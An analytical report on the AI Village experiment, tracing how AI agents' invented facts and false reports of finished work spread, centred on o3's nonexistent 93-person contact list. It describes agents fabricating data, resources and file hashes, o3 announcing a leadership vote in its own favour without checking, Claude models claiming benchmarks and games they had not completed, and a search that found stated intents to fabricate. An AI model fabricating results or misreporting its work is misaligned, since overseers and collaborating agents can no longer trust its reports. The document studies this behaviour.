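# How invented facts and false reports of finished work spread among agents in the AI Village

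## The AI Village and how its agents share information

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI models from several companies spend months on open-ended tasks in the real world. Each model runs as an agent, meaning it acts repeatedly through tools such as a computer, email and a group chat. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, started the Village in April 2025 and streams it on the web. The agents have raised money for charity, organised a gathering in a San Francisco park, sold their own merchandise and tried to reduce global poverty.

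Several times, one agent made something up and the others built on it. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and every other agent came to believe it existed. Tekofsky estimates in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that this wasted more than eight hours of every agent's time, or at least four working days, since the Village then ran for two hours a day. An error can spread this far because each agent sees very little of what the others do.

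### Origin and growth

The idea for the AI Village came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, who proposed giving 100 agents a computer each and streaming whatever they did. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first run as a test of that format with four models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, and o1 and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* announced the project a week after the run started. The agents' one goal was to raise as much money for charity as they could. They raised $1,984, though some agents were replaced during the run. Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment* names the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as a backer.

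According to Tekofsky, AI Digest wanted the project to reveal behavior that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. A benchmark can test whether a model solves a coding problem, but not what an agent does when it gets stuck halfway through a vague task, whether it fabricates information, or how it behaves among other agents.

The Village has grown a good deal since Tekofsky's review, which covers 2025. The 2026 figures come from Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, a Q&A from June, and Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's essay.

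| Period | Agents | Hours each weekday |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 |
| October–December 2025 | 10 to 11 | 4 to 5 |
| June 2026 | more than 15 | 4 |
| Later in 2026 | 27 | 8 |

A July 2026 version of Binksmith's answers, published in the AI Village newsletter, already mentions the eight-hour day. The number of agents has probably risen past 27. On 22 November 2026, AI Digest's *DeepSeek News Wire*, one agent's page, listed 48 models before those that have evidently left. But the page gives no total, and some of the 48 may belong to a separate Open-Chat Village that runs alongside the main one.

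AI Digest sets each goal with a message in the chat and repeats it in every agent's prompt. In 2025 a goal lasted one to four weeks; by mid-2026 a new one usually came every Monday. Staff send perhaps one to four steering messages a week and otherwise try not to intervene. Village days are counted from 2 April 2025, which is Day 1. The count includes weekends, when the agents usually do not work, so 31 December 2025 was Day 274.

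### One agent's working cycle

A language model takes in text and images and puts out text. To make it an agent, AI Digest wrapped it in software, which engineers call scaffolding. Binksmith describes the cycle as it stood in June 2026:

1. The server sends the model a prompt. It opens with AI Digest's description of the agent's situation, tools and goal. Then comes the memory file, a text that the agent wrote for itself. Last come recent events: messages from the group chat, the agent's own latest actions, and the thoughts it wrote down as it took them.
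2. The model replies by choosing one tool, for instance a click at certain coordinates or a message to the chat.
3. The server carries out that single action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt that includes it. The model then acts again.
4. After 40 actions the software encourages the agent to consolidate. The agent notes whatever it wants to remember from the current session, and the server adds the note to the end of the memory file.
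5. A new session starts with the updated memory file in the prompt.

Kozobarich adds that recent chat and a limited history of computer sessions carry over. Anything else from the old session reaches the new one only if the agent wrote it down.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the file passes a set length, the agent has to rewrite it in shorter form. Consolidation covers both this shortening and the regular adding of notes. AI Digest asks the agents to keep as much as they can, and the software rejects a rewrite that is far too short. In May 2026 one agent tried to cut a file of about 13,500 characters to about 4,000. According to AI Digest's page on the agent's goal at the time, the agent reported in the chat that the software had refused and had given a minimum of 7,500, a figure that comes only from the agent.

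Memory files persist from one goal to the next, so an agent can act on something it wrote months earlier. In the cycle Binksmith describes, no step checks a new entry against the screenshots before storing it. Kozobarich observes that shortening tends to keep a conclusion but drop the doubts attached to it, which is one way a memory file can preserve an error.

This describes the 2026 design, and some 2025 sessions differed in detail. AI Digest has not published the scaffolding's code, but its *AI Village dataset* includes a dated log of changes to prompts, tools and memory. Anyone comparing early with late behaviour needs to check it against that log.

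### The routes a claim can take

An agent's prompt contains its own screenshots and reasoning, along with chat messages from the other agents. If one agent posts that it has sent an email, the others see only that message and would have to check whether the email exists. Tekofsky reports that the agents assumed for weeks that they all shared one computer, and discovered only on Day 35 that each had its own.

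The group chat is the fastest route because each new message is automatically added to the prompts of the agents in the room. By 2026 AI Digest usually split the chat into two rooms. The #best room holds the most capable model from each of the leading companies and the best open-source model, and #rest holds all the other agents. When the chat is split, a claim made in one room has to reach the other by a different route.

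There is decent evidence that chat messages change what agents do. In August 2025 the agents competed to complete as many online games as possible in a week. Some announced in the chat which games they were beating, others copied those choices, and the copiers scored higher than they would have alone, by Tekofsky's account. When AI Digest reran the goal without shared information, the agents stayed with the first game they landed on. So the chat that spread the contact list also spreads good tips, which an agent would miss if it ignored the other agents.

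Agents have to open email, shared documents and code repositories to see what is in them. Each agent has a Google Workspace account, with Gmail and Google Docs, and a GitHub account in a shared organisation where the agents store their projects. Binksmith notes that today's agents often do not bother to read incoming email. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents lost two full days in August 2025 over a Google Form that only o3 could open, until a human found the right address. An agent that cannot open a file has to trust another agent's account of its contents or work without it. DeepSeek-V3.2 is always in a similar position because it cannot process images and works only through typed commands, so it sometimes has to ask other agents to do things on a graphical screen.

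An agent passes information to its later self mainly through its memory file. It can also use documents and repositories, if it remembers to look at them. Agents now also have a search tool that lets them ask a question about a range of dates. Another AI, which sees the full chat transcript for those dates, writes the answer. The transcript can establish that someone claimed to have finished a task, but it is much weaker evidence that the task was finished.

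In the early months, the agents also got information from human viewers, since anyone watching could write in the chat. Viewers both introduced errors and corrected them. AI Digest's timeline mentions trolls who fooled the agents with stories of surging squirrel stocks. In another case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thank-you email to donors and made up the address, and a human had to point out that the address was not real and that debugging would not help.

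AI Digest has given two dates for the end of this arrangement. Binksmith says the chat was open to viewers from April to August 2025. Tekofsky says it closed midway through the merchandise competition, which ran from 26 June to 15 July, and that no humans were in the chat from July to September. Tekofsky's account is more specific and probably more accurate. By either account, people could still write to the agents in the chat while the agents were looking for the contact list, but could no longer do so when the agents began sending false endorsements to charities that autumn. The agents still received emails from outside and occasional messages from staff.

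### Hallucination, false completion and lie

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, whether or not it intends to deceive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's made-up email address is a clear example.

A false completion is a report, whatever its cause, that a task was done when it was not. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the agent of that name applied the term to itself, logging "False Completion Instance #4" when it suspected it had said it had posted a reply but never did.

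A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false and means the listener to believe it. For a model, the nearest thing to evidence of this is its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, published in November 2025, Tekofsky wrote that to count as lying, an agent would have to express the intent to lie in its chain of thought and then do so. By then, AI Digest had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours and had noticed no such case. It had noticed plenty of self-serving falsehoods, but Tekofsky declined to call them lies because nobody could tell what the intent behind them was.

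In a later, larger search, AI Digest went through 109,000 summaries of chains of thought and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intent to fabricate information and then did so, according to Tekofsky's review of 2025. Some of these agents reported fake web addresses, and others reported actions they had never taken. A false report of finished work can therefore be an honest error or something close to a lie, and its wording alone doesn't show which. The 64 cases are not a full count of deception, because a model can mislead without first writing down that it means to, and a summary can leave out the stated intent.

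### The record and its reliability

AI Digest has kept an unusually full record of the Village. Its dataset, available to researchers on request, holds about 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and 1.14 million computer-use steps, nearly all with screenshots. Viewers can also replay any moment on the website. The chat is good evidence of what an agent said and when, but AI Digest advises researchers to treat an agent's account of what it did as a claim and check it against the screenshots.

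AI Digest's posts draw on this material and often quote the agents' reasoning, which makes them the best secondary source, but they are selective. Binksmith acknowledges that the staff can report only a fraction of what happens and that much goes unnoticed. Even the first recap, which covered about 60 hours of activity across five channels, started from automatic summaries.

The pages on single goals and single agents need the most care. A Claude model writes their summaries, which carry a notice that they "might contain inaccuracies". According to the dataset's documentation, one reason is that the model does not see inside the computer sessions. It works from what the agents said, so it can repeat an agent's false claim to have finished a task. This seems to have happened with the benchmark goal of July and August 2025. The summary on AI Digest's timeline says Claude Opus 4 got through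 more than 50 benchmarks, but Tekofsky's review found that the agent had claimed more than 50 and done only a fraction of them. Where the summaries conflict with staff accounts, the staff accounts deserve more weight.

Even a complete record would cover only one run. Each model has a single persistent copy in the Village, with a single memory, so it is hard to tell a habit of the model from an accident of that copy's history. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly recorded user interface errors in its memory and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a bug. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same pattern, which cannot be determined from the Village. AI Digest therefore calls its results existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can occur but not how often to expect it elsewhere. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site. The one notable exception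 to the single-copy rule was a second Claude Opus 4.5, which AI Digest ran in different scaffolding to test its own software. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference in competence between the two copies.

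## How false facts and false reports of finished work begin

In 2025, false facts and false reports of finished work in the Village usually began when an agent lacked something it needed, such as a file or proof that a step had worked, and substituted something plausible.

### Placeholder data taken for real

OpenAI's o3, which was in the Village from 16 April 2025 until late November, produced the clearest cases. In *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, an interview from early 2026, Tekofsky describes setting up a separate test village and asking several models to start a Twitter account. Their memory files were empty, so nothing from earlier months could affect the result. The Claude models refused on ethical grounds or stopped at a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-5 kept trying. o3 also got stuck, but it offered to report a handle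 and a password that it had made up.

At that point o3 had misled nobody, because it had labelled the details as invented. But a shortened memory file can easily keep a handle and drop the note that it is only a placeholder. When o3 next reads the file, it finds a specific account name in its own notes and has little reason to doubt it. In Tekofsky's account, o3 even starts to rationalise why the data exists. Tekofsky thinks o3 "fooled itself", though someone who sees only the end of this process may think it is lying to the others.

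Tekofsky gives two more examples in the November 2025 article on falsehoods in the Village. While Tekofsky was writing it, o3 failed to find some data and recorded in its memory file that it had created "synthetic" data instead. In another test with empty memory files, AI Digest asked agents to build a personal website, and o3 invented a person named Alex Doe for it. The surname might alert a human reader, but many of o3's placeholders are unusually plausible, according to Tekofsky, which makes them harder to recognise once they are no longer labelled as placeholders.

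Tekofsky also compared o3 with the other models in the Village and found that it invented placeholder data and then forgot the data was fake "a lot", a habit Tekofsky says none of the other agents had. The article gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unknown. The tests with empty memory files are better evidence that o3 would invent data without any Village history to influence it. They can't show whether it would forget the data was fake, because a fresh agent hasn't shortened its memory yet. The Twitter test also didn't put every model in the same position, since a Claude model that refuses on ethical grounds never has to choose between reporting a failure and inventing a result. Tekofsky notes in the interview that agents with a long history sometimes lack the objections that fresh copies raise.

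The claim that only o3 did this may also be out of date. In late August 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI's agents, AI Digest wrote in *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* that the Gemini models "casually make up data".

One long search may show what happens when a placeholder is no longer labeled as one. During the games competition of August 2025, o3 spent nearly all of the five days looking for an "environment matrix" spreadsheet that it believed it had worked on during the preceding holiday. Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, concludes that the spreadsheet probably never existed, since o3 did not find it in five days. That is weak evidence, because o3 was very bad at finding things. According to AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit*, o3 had just spent Days 120 to 133 scrolling through the version history of another spreadsheet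 without reaching the snapshot it wanted. Even if the environment matrix never existed, nobody has shown that it began as a placeholder.

### Resources the agents did not have

In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Within hours, o3 had invented a budget and used it to start looking for a venue in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. The agents had no money. Over the next 26 days they sent eight emails to venues: one from o3, three from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and four from Claude Opus 4, which joined partway through. Sonnet negotiated with one venue before learning that it charged $7,500. The agents then turned to free venues.

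When a library in Oakland did not answer its email, Opus 4 decided that somebody would have to call. Village agents could not speak or hear. Opus 4 realised it could not make the call, and Sonnet asked AI Digest's staff to do it. o3 insisted it had a phone and that the whole team could rely on it for calls. In the end a viewer offered to ring the library, then noticed that the agents could book online.

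Other agents misjudged their abilities too. A comment on AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* describes that agent pressing a "call" button and expecting it to work, although it had no audio input or output. An agent can notice when its own call fails, but nothing on the other agents' screens would have contradicted o3's claim to own a phone, and that claim gave them a reason to stop looking for one.

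AI Digest thinks o3's inventions made the venue search much harder for everyone, and suspects a Claude model would have led it better. That seems likely, but the false budget was only part of the problem. The agents averaged about one email every three days. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* also lists obstacles that a truthful agent would have met. Several venues required permits or non-profit status, and the library's free room closed at 5:30 p.m. on Saturdays, while the agents planned to start at 7. On Day 70 an organiser told them to give up on venues and pick a public park.

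Tekofsky suggests in *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests* that agents assume they have a budget and a phone because they tend to do what a human in their position would do, and a human organiser usually has both. In September 2025, the agents likewise planned an experiment on human subjects as university researchers would, with staff, payments to participants and an ethics board, none of which they had. Tekofsky reports that AI Digest had to step in to keep them from misleading participants about payment or ethical approval. A whole group of agents made these assumptions, so o3 is not the only agent that invents resources.

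### Answers given without looking

OpenAI's o4-mini joined the Village on 22 May 2025, in the middle of the event goal, and left the next day after about three active hours. AI Digest's *o4-mini* reports that the model began asking the other agents for status updates within minutes. It told them that the master draft of their story, *Resonance*, was about 4,500 words long, or 8,000 with all the branches, and described the story's structure. No master draft existed, only fragments in several documents.

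An organiser stepped in about ten minutes after o4-mini arrived: "I think you're making a bunch of stuff up." A new agent didn't have to know every answer, the organiser added, but invented ones would confuse the viewers and the other agents. o4-mini apologised for presenting assumptions as facts. It later admitted that its searches had found no master draft and that there might not be one. (AI Digest's page on the goal puts this exchange on Day 48. The timeline and o4-mini's memory file both point to 22 May, which was Day 51.)

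Forgetting can't explain this error, because o4-mini had only just arrived and wasn't relying on months of shortened notes. It may have picked up some of the plot from the chat, where GPT-4.1 had written out the story earlier, but the word counts have no known source. They also discourage checking, because a listener will assume that anyone who quotes two lengths has seen the document.

o3 did something similar during the same goal, with more at stake for itself. Viewers had urged the agents to hold a public vote on whether o3 should go on leading the project. When they asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favour without looking, according to Tekofsky. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then checked and found that 9 of the 13 votes were against o3, which gave up the position. Either agent could have opened the source or admitted that it did not know. o3's view of itself is no guide here: in a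 questionnaire on AI Digest's *o3*, it said it was less afraid of saying "I don't know" than other models.

### Work reported as finished

A false completion differs from these cases because the agent has usually done something. It has opened the game or written part of the document, and its report goes beyond what it achieved. Tekofsky and Binksmith describe these examples from the summer of 2025:

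| Agent | Goal | What the agent reported | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Merchandise store | Outreach emails sent; Instagram and Google landing pages set up | None of it, according to a fan who wrote in |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Benchmark | A working controller for wheeled robots | It had run no tests and had no robot |
| Claude Opus 4 | Benchmark | More than 50 tests completed | It had done a fraction of them |
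| Claude Opus 4 | Games | Minesweeper won, with all ten mines flagged | It had flagged four |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Games | Mahjong Solitaire won | It had not matched a single pair of tiles |

The evidence on Sonnet's store is more mixed than the table shows. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a machine-written summary, says that Sonnet did try to send outreach emails, but they bounced because it had used a domain that does not exist. The summary also mentions a Google Ads campaign that never launched. If the summary is right, Sonnet may have assumed without checking that its emails had arrived. In that case, it would have invented only the landing pages.

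In its benchmark run, Opus 4 reported partial work as a long list of successes. The agents had spent the first part of the goal writing documents about tests they might take, until an organiser told them on Day 118 to start doing things. Opus 4 claimed 30 completed tests by Day 122 and 50 by Day 128. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4* credits it with 11 on Day 122 alone, including a podcast series and a library of 51 resources. At three hours a day, that is about 16 minutes per test. Binksmith explains that Opus 4 kept up this pace by doing only part of the work, such as writing a podcast script but never recording it. In other tests it built web pages whose controls did nothing. It made a cursory attempt to test one of these pages, gave up, and then reported success and claimed features the page did not have.

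Binksmith writes that Opus 4 claimed 95 tests, while Tekofsky's later review gives the number as "over 50". The larger number is probably the total for the whole group, since the agents together tested themselves on about 95 tasks, according to AI Digest's summary of the goal. Opus 4 itself reported 52 tests and a "100% success rate".

Opus 4.1's claimed Mahjong win is the strangest of these cases. On its first day in the Village, the agent opened the game, clicked on tiles that did not match, and eventually declared victory. In its chain of thought, it praised its own moves and described the resulting board, although the real board never changed. Tekofsky says in the interview that it was playing a parallel game "in its head". In the first message quoted in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!*, it reports only "good progress matching pairs". Opus 4.1 later called itself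 the only agent to have completed a game of Mahjong Solitaire, according to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.1*. The Claude model that summarised the week for AI Digest accepted this and named Opus 4.1 the likely winner, although by Binksmith's count none of the seven agents won a game that week.

Misread screenshots, which were common among the agents of 2025, explain part of this. Opus 4 reported that no mines were left in Minesweeper when the counter showed six, and it seems to have misread the counter. In the merchandise competition it claimed twice as many sales as it had made, and Binksmith thinks it honestly misread the sales dashboard. But misreading alone should produce false reports of failure as well as success, and Binksmith's impression is that agents imagine success much more often.

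The overreporting could come from a bias in the models or from when agents stop working. An agent that wrongly thinks it has failed will often try again and may discover its mistake, but one that wrongly thinks it has succeeded moves on to the next task. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error when it tried more than 19 games and declared most of them broken after its own misclicks. Overreporting also varied within a single agent. Sonnet exaggerated freely in the benchmark goal, but in the games goal it recognised when it was making no progress.

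### Whether the agents meant to deceive

None of this shows that an agent knew its claim was false, but such cases do occur. Tekofsky reported that AI Digest's search of 109,000 chain-of-thought summaries found 64 stated intents to fabricate, or about one per 1,700 summaries. The staff had not noticed any such cases as late as November 2025.

But much of an agent's reasoning is about where to click or what to read next and offers no occasion to deceive anyone, so 0.06% is not the rate at which agents deceive. A useful rate would divide by the number of false claims, which nobody has counted. The 64 cases would be 6.4% of the false claims if the summaries covered 1,000 of them, or 0.64% if they covered 10,000.

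The count of 64 is uncertain and probably too low. When Sonnet made up user numbers for an email promoting a puzzle game, its chain of thought contained only the phrase "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". Sonnet gave a motive there but didn't say the numbers were invented, so a search for stated intent could easily miss the case. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found a related gap. Across more than 9,000 test cases, 11 models systematically underreported, in their reasoning, hints that had been planted in the questions. But leaving out a hint is not the same as hiding a plan to deceive, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many cases AI Digest missed.

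The count could also include some cases that were not deception, because an agent can make something up without meaning to mislead anyone, as o3 did with its openly made-up Twitter password. The fake web addresses and invented actions among the 64 seem worse than a labelled placeholder, but the review doesn't sort the cases by agent or seriousness. AI Digest also qualified a newer finding in August 2026, when it named DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent with the highest rate of duping others, at least as far as it had been able to detect.

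An agent's actions can sometimes be better evidence than its writing of whether it believed a false claim. o3 spent most of a week searching for a spreadsheet it had invented, which would make no sense if it knew the spreadsheet didn't exist. Its false budget hampered the venue search, which was its own main task. These look like sincere errors. The false answer about the vote result is harder to excuse, because it would have kept o3 in charge, and Tekofsky saw o3 make itself the centre of a project on false grounds several times. Tekofsky says in the interview that o3 can come across as manipulative to an outside observer, but declines to claim that it is. Binksmith is just as unsure whether Opus 4's claimed Minesweeper win was a naive hallucination or a "willful" misrepresentation.

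## The 93-person contact list that never existed

In June 2025, another of o3's invented facts dominated the work of all four agents then in the Village: o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agents' goal, which began on 16 May (Day 45), was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. On Day 70 Adam Binksmith ended the venue search and told the agents to concentrate on getting people to come. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco, and the agents settled on 18 June, which left them eight days to find an audience. Sonnet made a sign-up form and started tweeting about the event. Then, according to AI Digest's recap, o3 brought up a mailing list of 93 people "for no apparent reason". It also claimed to have a "personal alumni slack" (a chat group of former classmates), but it had invented both the list and the group.

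### The claim and the empty file

An AI model has no former classmates, so the other agents could have dismissed the Slack group without looking anything up. The contact list was more believable, because people who organise an event for 100 guests usually have a mailing list, and the agents had been sending emails for weeks. But nothing they are known to have done could have produced 93 addresses. They had written to only a handful of venues, and the sign-up form was new.

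The others also had a reason to be wary of o3. The day before the goal began, o3 had talked of paying for a venue with "the shared Agent Village credit card". AI Digest's *Holiday*, a page on the agents' free days in May, quotes Binksmith's reply: "There is no agent village credit card, I think that's a hallucination." The agents switched to crowdfunding and ticket sales. Despite the correction, within a day or so o3 was planning with a budget that did not exist either.

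When o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet had only o3's word that it existed. Sonnet could have asked where the file was and opened it. Asking for some of the names would have been a weaker test, because o3 had already shown, with the vote on its leadership, that it would make up an answer. Sonnet did neither and instead took the instruction as a request to create a file, which it named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" and left empty.

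At that moment Sonnet had better evidence than any other agent, since it had just created the file and left it empty. To the others, the file could look like confirmation, because the word "Export" suggested that somebody had taken the data from another system, and the number matched o3's claim. Even opening the file might not have corrected them, because an empty file with that name looks like a failed export. An agent could reasonably conclude that the 93 contacts had existed and were now missing.

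A better check was to look at where the file came from. Google Drive shows who owns a file and when it was created, and it keeps earlier versions of documents and spreadsheets. If Sonnet made the file there, which seems likely since the agents later searched Drive for the list, those details would have shown that the file was new and had never contained any contacts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes a stricter version of this check, in which each change to a shared file is tagged with who made it and on what evidence. Those tags would have shown whether Sonnet had found the file or just created it.

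Reid and colleagues also overstate the file's role in spreading the belief. They write that every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and that the belief passed from agent to agent "with no message ever being sent". But they also report that o3 asked Sonnet to look up the list, and that request was a message. The agents kept mentioning the list afterwards, and viewers kept answering them, so Opus 4 and Gemini had other ways to hear of it.

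A narrower version of the claim could still be true, because an agent that found the file could believe in the list without another message about it. But neither AI Digest nor Reid and colleagues identify an agent that was convinced this way, so it is unclear how much the file added to what the agents were already telling one another.

### Four days of searching

All four agents then tried to recover the list for four days straight, according to AI Digest. They searched Google Drive for a CSV file, a plain-text table file that people often use to export contacts.

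The agents had some reason to persist, because they had previously been unable to open Drive files that did exist. In mid-May, several agents got "not found" errors when they tried to open their shared project folder. After a staff member changed the settings, the agents could find some files by searching but not by browsing. Google then signed some of the agents out. Agents that remembered these problems, or had notes on them, knew that a file could exist even if nobody could open it.

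That is a good reason to search twice, but it can't justify four days. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the list exists, and that each search would miss an existing file half the time. After four failed searches, its confidence should drop to 36%, and after eight to about 3%. These numbers are illustrative, and the real searches were not independent, since four agents using the same search box can all make the same mistake. The agents' confidence should have fallen more slowly, but it should still have fallen. They could also have tried a different kind of check, such as asking who had last seen an actual name on the list.

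According to AI Digest's machine-written page on the goal, o3 instead offered SHA-256 hashes of files that were not there. SHA-256 turns a file's contents into a 64-character string, called a hash. The same contents always give the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one, so people use hashes to confirm that two copies of a file match. Nobody can work out a file's hash without having its contents, so o3 must either have made the hashes up or computed them from some other file.

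To another agent reading the chat, though, any 64 hexadecimal characters look like a real hash. They also suggest that whoever posted them has opened the file, much as o4-mini's word counts suggested that it had read the story's master draft. The other agents could check by asking o3 for the file and computing its hash themselves. The hash command returns an error if the file is missing. Agents were able to run such commands, since Sonnet had used typed commands in May to fix Gemini's browser.

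One possible innocent explanation is that o3 ran the procedure on Sonnet's empty file. Anyone with the chat log could test this by looking for a hash that begins with e3b0c442, as the SHA-256 hash of every empty file does. The goal page doesn't reproduce the hashes and the staff's recap doesn't mention them, so they are the least certain detail of the search. They do fit o3's later behaviour. According to AI Digest's page on the agent, o3 attached SHA-256 hashes to what it called evidence bundles during the poverty goal that autumn.

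Several viewers repeatedly told the agents in the chat that the list had never existed, but the agents kept searching. They had some reason not to believe every viewer. During the same goal, viewers had correctly reminded them that they had no budget and taught them how to paste a link, but others had sent them to look at cat pictures or read about a "Liberation protocol" for AI. A viewer's denial was therefore useful but inconclusive evidence.

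It did give the agents something specific to check. If the list was real, somebody had compiled it, and there should be some trace of that work from before o3 mentioned it. Any viewer could look for that trace in the replay on the Village website, so an agent could have asked the viewer who objected to find the first message about the list and say what came before it.

Kozobarich describes a similar, undated incident in which agents searched for a hallucinated document and thought the humans who corrected them were gaslighting them. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote in a history of the Village that the agents in that incident chose to trust their shared experience over what the people in charge told them. Kozobarich's incident may be a retelling of the contact-list episode, but its agents searched for one day, while the agents of June 2025 searched for four. The recap also ends with the agents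 accepting that the list had never existed. Without a firmer link between the two, the gaslighting story isn't evidence of what the agents thought of their viewers that June.

The same agents lost track of things that did exist. Gemini had used an image generator to make art for the story and emailed one picture to all the others, who ignored it. It never shared most of the rest, and AI Digest's staff recovered the art from Gemini's computer after the event. AI Digest contrasts this with the list and says it does not yet know why some information enters the agents' collective memory while other information "bounces off". One difference is that somebody had to look up the list after o3's claim, while Gemini's picture required no action from anyone.

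### The rebuilt lists

When the search failed, Opus 4 decided to rebuild the list from the addresses in its own mailbox. The resulting list contained the other agents and AI Digest's helpdesk. Sonnet did something similar and also included three venues. o3 eventually added some San Francisco media outlets to its version.

This was the best test anyone ran during the episode, although none of the agents seems to have meant it as one. If 93 people had emailed the agents their addresses, or the agents had written to them, the mailboxes should have contained some sign of them. Opus 4 found no members of the public there. The addresses could in theory have come from elsewhere, so the result doesn't rule out a list, but it does rule out the most obvious way the agents could have collected one.

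The agents treated the rebuilt list as a partial recovery. This was risky because the file had been empty and now held working addresses under a familiar name, so an agent that opened it later might think it had found part of the original. Keeping the word "rebuilt" in the title and recording which mailbox each address came from would have prevented this.

The rebuilt lists were also useless for the event. The agents and the helpdesk could not attend, and the venues had dealt with the agents only as possible customers. Only the media outlets made sense to add, since they might have publicised the event, but o3 was then assembling a new press list and no longer recovering an old one.

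### Binksmith's message

On Day 73, Friday 13 June, Binksmith wrote to the agents in the chat. He had heard that they believed their sign-up form had received responses that were later lost, and he told them "categorically" that this was incorrect. He explained that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory".

The agents had good reason to give Binksmith's word more weight than a viewer's remark. He ran the Village and could read their chat and memories. By then each agent's own notes mentioned the list, and a viewer who said only that the list was not real did not explain why. Binksmith told the agents how a false memory could have got into all four memory files at once.

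He may also have helped to create the conditions for it. On Day 43 he had noticed that at least three of the four agents were usually writing Google Docs, and usually getting stuck when they tried to share them. He told them to use their memories instead, and they recorded the advice with "do-not-prune" flags to avoid deleting it, according to AI Digest. The advice was sensible, given how much time they were losing. But when a list of 93 people is only mentioned in an agent's memory file, the agent has no document to open to check whether the list exists.

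The message doesn't mention a contact list, the number 93 or Sonnet's file, so it may refer to a second error. The agents had trouble with their sign-up forms that week. On Day 71 they made several, none of which worked for the public, and o3 kept posting shortened links that led nowhere. An agent could easily have concluded from the broken forms alone that responses had been lost.

But this was more likely the same error in a new form. The file was called an export, and people often export contacts from sign-up forms. Agents that could not find the 93 people may have come to believe that they had signed up and that their details had gone missing. AI Digest's page on the goal also prints the message directly below its description of the list. That is only modest support, because the Claude model that wrote the page could have put two separate errors together. Binksmith's description of one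 agent's invention spreading into every memory does match the recap's account of the list.

On Day 76, three days after the message, Opus 4 opened the form and found eight real sign-ups. This is consistent with Binksmith's denial that responses had been lost, since these were still in the form, and some or all of them may have come in over the weekend. Until Opus 4 looked, the agents thought they had no confirmed guests, although they could have opened the form at any time.

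The recap reports that the agents recognised after four days that the list had never existed, but not what made them give up. Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in to end the search, which fits Binksmith's message if the four days ran from Day 70 to Day 73.

### The conflict over dates

AI Digest has published two dates for the episode. The recap, which its staff wrote, puts the invention after the end of the venue search, and so on Day 70 or later. The machine-written goal page describes the list, the Drive searches and the hashes under the heading of Day 63, when the agents were still looking for a venue. The main dates, converted from the Village's calendar, are these:

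| Day | Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 3 June | Goal page's date for the list and the hashes |
| 70 | 10 June | Binksmith ends the venue search; o3 picks the park |
| 71 | 11 June | Agents struggle to share a working sign-up form |
| 73 | 13 June | Binksmith's message about lost responses |
| 76 | 16 June | Opus 4 finds eight real sign-ups |
| 78 | 18 June | The event in Dolores Park |

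The recap's order is more likely to be right. Four working days that start on Day 70 end on Day 73, the day of Binksmith's message. The goal page puts that message under Day 63, ten days too early, so the entry evidently mixes material from different dates. The page also puts o4-mini's arrival three days early and lists Larissa Schiavo's offer to host the event under Day 76. *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo's first-hand account of the event, dates the offer to 17 June, which was Day 77.

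The recap has weaknesses too. It says the staff asked the agents to drop the venue search "by day 20". The twentieth calendar day of the goal was Day 64, which would fit with a list invented in early June. But the recap also says the search lasted 26 days, which gives Day 70. Some of its details may also come from the agents. According to AI Digest's *Holiday* page for the week after the event, Binksmith interviewed the agents on Day 79 for a blog recap. By then they had been recording and revising their memories of the list for days.

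Both accounts could also be partly right. o3 might have mentioned the list around Day 63, and the agents might have written it into their memories and only looked for it once they needed guests. The goal page says that they "kept referencing" the list, which suggests they had believed in it for a while. The time of the first chat message to mention the 93 people would settle the question, but neither account gives it. Anyone can check by searching for the number in AI Digest's replay and dataset, which cover those days.

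### The cost

If the search lasted four days, at two hours a day, it took the four agents at most 32 agent-hours, and probably less. The timestamps on the goal page suggest that sessions ran from 18:00 to 20:00 on the page's clock. Binksmith ended the venue search at 18:08 on Day 70 and sent his message about the lost responses at 19:32 on Day 73. On that schedule, the agents ran for 7 hours and 24 minutes between the two.

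They didn't spend all of that time on the list either. On Day 71 they made several sign-up forms and needed dozens of attempts to share a working link. Tekofsky's estimate of more than eight hours for every agent therefore looks slightly high, unless the search began before Day 70 or continued after Binksmith's message.

Eight hours would be a sixth of the 48 hours each agent spent on the goal over 24 weekdays. The timing made the loss worse. The search took up to four of the seven working days from the choice of the park to the event, counting both. Those were the days on which Binksmith had asked the agents to concentrate on getting people to come.

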